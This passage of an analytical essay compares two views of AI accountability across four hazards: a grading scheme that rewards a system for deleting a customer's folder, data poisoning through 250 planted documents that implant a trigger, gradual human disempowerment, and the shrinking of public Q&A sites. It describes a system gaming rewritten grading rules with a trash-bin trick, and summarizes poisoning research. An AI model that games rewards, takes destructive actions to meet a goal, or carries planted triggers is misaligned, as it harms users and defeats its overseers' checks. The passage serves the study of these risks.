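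In the storage case, an investigator with the agent view first notices that the system chose deletion. She holds the developer responsible for releasing it and tests whether it destroys other things its goal doesn't mention. An investigator with the artifact view starts with the engineer's grading rules, which gave 13 points for deleting the folder and 1 for the careful answer. He holds both the developer and the firm responsible and has the rules rewritten.

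Suppose the new rules subtract 20 points for deleting anything the customer can't restore. Deleting the folder now scores −7, so the careful answer scores higher. But the system may learn to move the folder to a free trash bin that empties itself after 30 days. The customer can still restore the folder when the task is graded, so this scores 13 again. The engineer overlooked this trick, and anyone else who only reads the rules probably will too. A reviewer who watches what the system does under the new rules is more likely to catch it, but if she never asks who wrote them, she won't find out that the same engineer left backups out of forty other practice tasks.

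Here each investigator's work makes the other's more useful, but they conflict over secrecy. The artifact investigator wants the developer to publish its grading rules and tests so that people can be held to account. But the next model may learn from the published tests, and then leave the folder alone in the test but still delete things in situations the tests don't describe. The developer could show its current tests to an independent auditor and publish them once it stops using them. Outsiders would have to wait to see the tests, but the tests would remain useful.

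### Planted documents

A saboteur can try to corrupt a model by publishing documents on websites where developers collect training text. Earlier researchers assumed that the saboteur must control a certain percentage of that text. If so, large models would be safer, because they learn from more text and the saboteur would have to publish more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. This is the study by Anthropic and two British institutes in which planted documents made models produce gibberish. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If success had depended on the percentage of planted text, the largest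 models would have needed more than 5,000 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted examples in later safety training to make a model comply with harmful requests. In another test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on at least 38 times as much text as the largest model in the study, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would corrupt a model of that size.

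The artifact view is a good starting point for dealing with sabotaged training data, because its defenders already ask where training text came from and who could have altered it. They would hold the saboteur responsible, along with any developer who collected text carelessly, and would have developers record the source of every document. But these records alone won't reveal the sabotage, and random checks can easily miss it. If 250 of a developer's ten billion documents are planted and its staff read a million at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the planted ones.

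People with the agent view would first notice that a model can behave well in every test and badly afterward, as Bengio and colleagues warned. Testers who don't know the trigger phrase are unlikely to come across it, but a guardrail can block dangerous actions even if no one knows why the model attempted them. The agent view could mislead an investigator into attributing the behavior to a goal that the model developed in training. She may then retrain this model but leave the documents that caused the behavior in the training data for the next one.

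The guardrail and the records work best together. When the guardrail blocks something strange, engineers can use the records to find related documents from the same source and remove them before they train another model.

A stricter remedy under the artifact view is to accept text only from people who have proved their identity. This would make saboteurs easier to catch, but it would exclude some people whose warnings are most useful for safety. For example, a data worker who has signed a nondisclosure agreement can describe a dangerous instruction only anonymously. Developers could keep anonymous text for pretraining and require known authors for the much smaller collections they use in safety training, where checking every author is practical. Pretraining would still be exposed to the attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

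### Losing influence without a takeover

The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. A summary of the same name by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, explains that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well partly because they depend on people as workers, customers and voters. If AI systems take over the work and the thinking, institutions lose one of their main reasons to serve people.

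The bookkeeping firm could begin this process without noticing. It lets an AI system set prices and choose clients because a competitor has done so. Profits rise, but when the owners overrule the system a few years later, they lose money and decide not to do it again. By then nobody at the firm understands the business well enough to run it. The system pursues measured profit, so it gradually drops small clients the owners would have wanted to keep, without ever disobeying them.

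Something similar could happen in government if officials came to rely on AI systems they no longer understood well enough to change. Institutions could also affect each other. Companies that employ hardly anyone might lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that got its revenue from those companies would have less to fear from unemployed citizens. Media companies might use AI to produce more addictive entertainment, which could change what people want and how they vote.

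*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before any autonomous system takes their jobs. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do part of it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises the serious objection that people would still own the companies. Suppose that of every $100 an economy produces, workers receive $60 and owners $40. If AI systems do all the work and double production, the owners receive $200. Wages have disappeared, but all the money still belongs to people, who can tax it, spend it and decide what AI systems should produce. If developers had made AI trustworthy, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies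 would also have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement.

The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. Their author thinks a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those disasters.

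This is a strong reply to the claim that *all* people would lose power, but it is much weaker for people who own no shares. In the example, their income falls from part of $60 to nothing unless the owners agree to a tax. Ownership also gives people less control than the objection assumes. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies are doing, and a manager who sees the harm may go along with it because a competitor would otherwise take the business.

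Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out people who see it coming and organize against it. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, much as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank by making customers withdraw their money. This possibility makes a slow, unopposed decline less likely, though an upheaval might not leave ordinary people with more influence.

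Researchers with the agent view could miss this hazard almost entirely, because every system might pass their tests for power-seeking. But the objection about ownership depends on their work, because an owner whose AI adviser misleads him controls very little. These researchers would hold developers to account for how truthful the advice is.

The artifact view directs attention to the institution and the officials who delegate decisions. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi cite an example from Herbert Simon and two co-authors. The US Work Projects Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. There is no agreed way to calculate the right balance, so the choice is still political when an official leaves it to an AI system, but it is harder to recognize as political. One remedy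 is to require a named official to make such choices and give reasons.

Comparing AI with older institutions could make people complacent. Markets and bureaucracies depended on workers and clerks who could strike, leak documents or refuse an order. An institution run by AI systems would have no such people, so the history of older institutions is a poor guide to how citizens could correct it.

Kulveit and his co-authors suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Developing a delegate requires both views, because researchers would have to test whether it serves its owner and legislators would have to give its requests some legal force.

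The remedies conflict over human oversight. According to the notes, refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That seems right for a task with a clear measure of success, such as timing traffic lights. But in a choice like the one at the jobs agency, people disagree about what success is, so keeping the decision with someone they can vote out seems worth some loss of speed and skill.

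### When people stop answering in public

A programmer who lost a database in 2014 might have asked for help on Stack Overflow, where others with the same problem could read the answer. Today he would probably ask a chatbot. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the site received 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026.

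AI can't explain all of this decline. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg points out that the number of questions was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a moderators' strike disrupted the site in 2023. But by PPC Land's figures, annual questions fell by 39% in the six years from 2016 to 2022, then by 92% in the next three. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared the site with similar ones that ChatGPT should not have affected, and attribute part of the early drop to language models.

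Easy questions declined fastest. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions collapsed over the same period. If the same shares held across the whole site, advanced questions fell by nearly 90%, from about 17,000 in an average month of 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

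Some of the discussion may have moved elsewhere. *Good Question!* (2026) cites a finding that programming communities on Reddit, where members have stronger social ties, saw no comparable drop. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) suggests people may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. Even so, the public has lost access to discussion that a few companies now hold. OpenAI can train on many of its users' conversations, but other programmers and outside safety researchers can't read them.

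Wikipedia has held up much better. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six languages from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it wasn't, and found little evidence of any effect on edits or the number of editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to others, but the evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive. More recently, according to PPC Land, human traffic fell by 8% in a year, although automated crawlers raised total visits. The fall in human traffic could reduce editing later, because fewer readers would be there to notice and correct errors.

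Developers can replace some human text with text from their own models, but replacing all of it can make later models worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each round greatly reduced the damage. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models stopped getting steadily worse if new output was added to the human text instead of replacing it.

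A toy example explains the difference. Suppose a model reads a batch of human posts and estimates how many months a folder should sit unused before somebody deletes it. It then writes an equally large batch of posts that vary around its estimate, and the next model learns from those. Call the first model's expected squared error 1. If each model sees only its predecessor's posts, every generation adds another 1, and the tenth model's error is 10. If the posts accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the error after *n* generations is

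1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

That comes to about 1.55 for the tenth model and never exceeds 1.65. Filtering can help further, for example when a proof checker discards a model's errors before the next round of training.

A model can't discover changes in the world by rereading old posts or writing new ones. If a cloud provider changes its delete command so that it also erases backups, the model has to read current documentation, try the command, or learn from someone who lost a database that way.

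People with the artifact view notice this hazard first, because they see developers using up a resource their products depend on. They would hold AI companies and the owners of these sites accountable, and might have the companies pay for good public answers or publish solutions from chats with users' permission. They could underestimate how far AI can improve where a computer can check the results.

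A shortage of human text gives developers a reason to rely more on reward-based training, which is where Carlsmith expects unintended goals to arise. An analyst who takes the agent view might at first miss this risk and see only a technical problem that a better supply of data would solve. Once she recognized the risk, she would hold developers accountable for what the training teaches and test their agents on recently changed software. If the agents passed, she might not notice that people had lost a place to learn from one another.

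### When licensing keeps researchers out

Licensing could encourage people to keep contributing. *Good Question!* describes photographers on the site Unsplash who uploaded less, and left at higher rates, after their pictures became part of an AI training dataset. Contributors who had agreed to the use and received something for it might have stayed. Licenses also record who supplied what, which would help trace sabotage to its source.

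But safety researchers often depend on unlicensed data. Souly and colleagues saved money by running some of their tests on Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the code and copies of the models saved throughout training. Pythia learned from the Pile, a public collection of text that included nearly 200,000 pirated books until its host removed them in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish rights group. The removal was fair to the books' authors, but it made Pythia's training harder for outsiders to repeat on the same text.

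If every use required payment, Anthropic or OpenAI could afford it more easily than a university could. A contract might also bar a developer from showing the text to anyone else, so outsiders couldn't search it for planted documents. The conflict is mostly about access, so contributors could keep their royalties and still let approved researchers search the text for free on the developer's computers. Contributors would lose little, because the researchers wouldn't be selling a rival product. This arrangement would work for finding planted documents or tracing an output to its sources, but not for training a new model from scratch, as Tice and colleagues did. For that, researchers would need a cheap license or text that its authors had given away.

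| Hazard | Agent view: first concern and remedy | Artifact view: first concern and remedy | Where the remedies compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful means to an assigned end | The system chose deletion; test it and limit its actions | The grading rules rewarded deletion; correct them and keep backups | Published tests can leak into training |
| Planted documents | The model may misbehave only after a trigger; block dangerous actions | Someone altered the training text; record and check sources | Identity checks exclude anonymous warnings |
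| Gradual loss of influence | AI advisers may mislead their owners; test their honesty | Officials hand over political choices; require named people to decide | Human control may mean worse decisions |
| Fewer public contributions | Developers rely more on rewards; test what models learn from them | Companies use up shared knowledge; pay for and publish answers | Licensing can keep safety researchers out |
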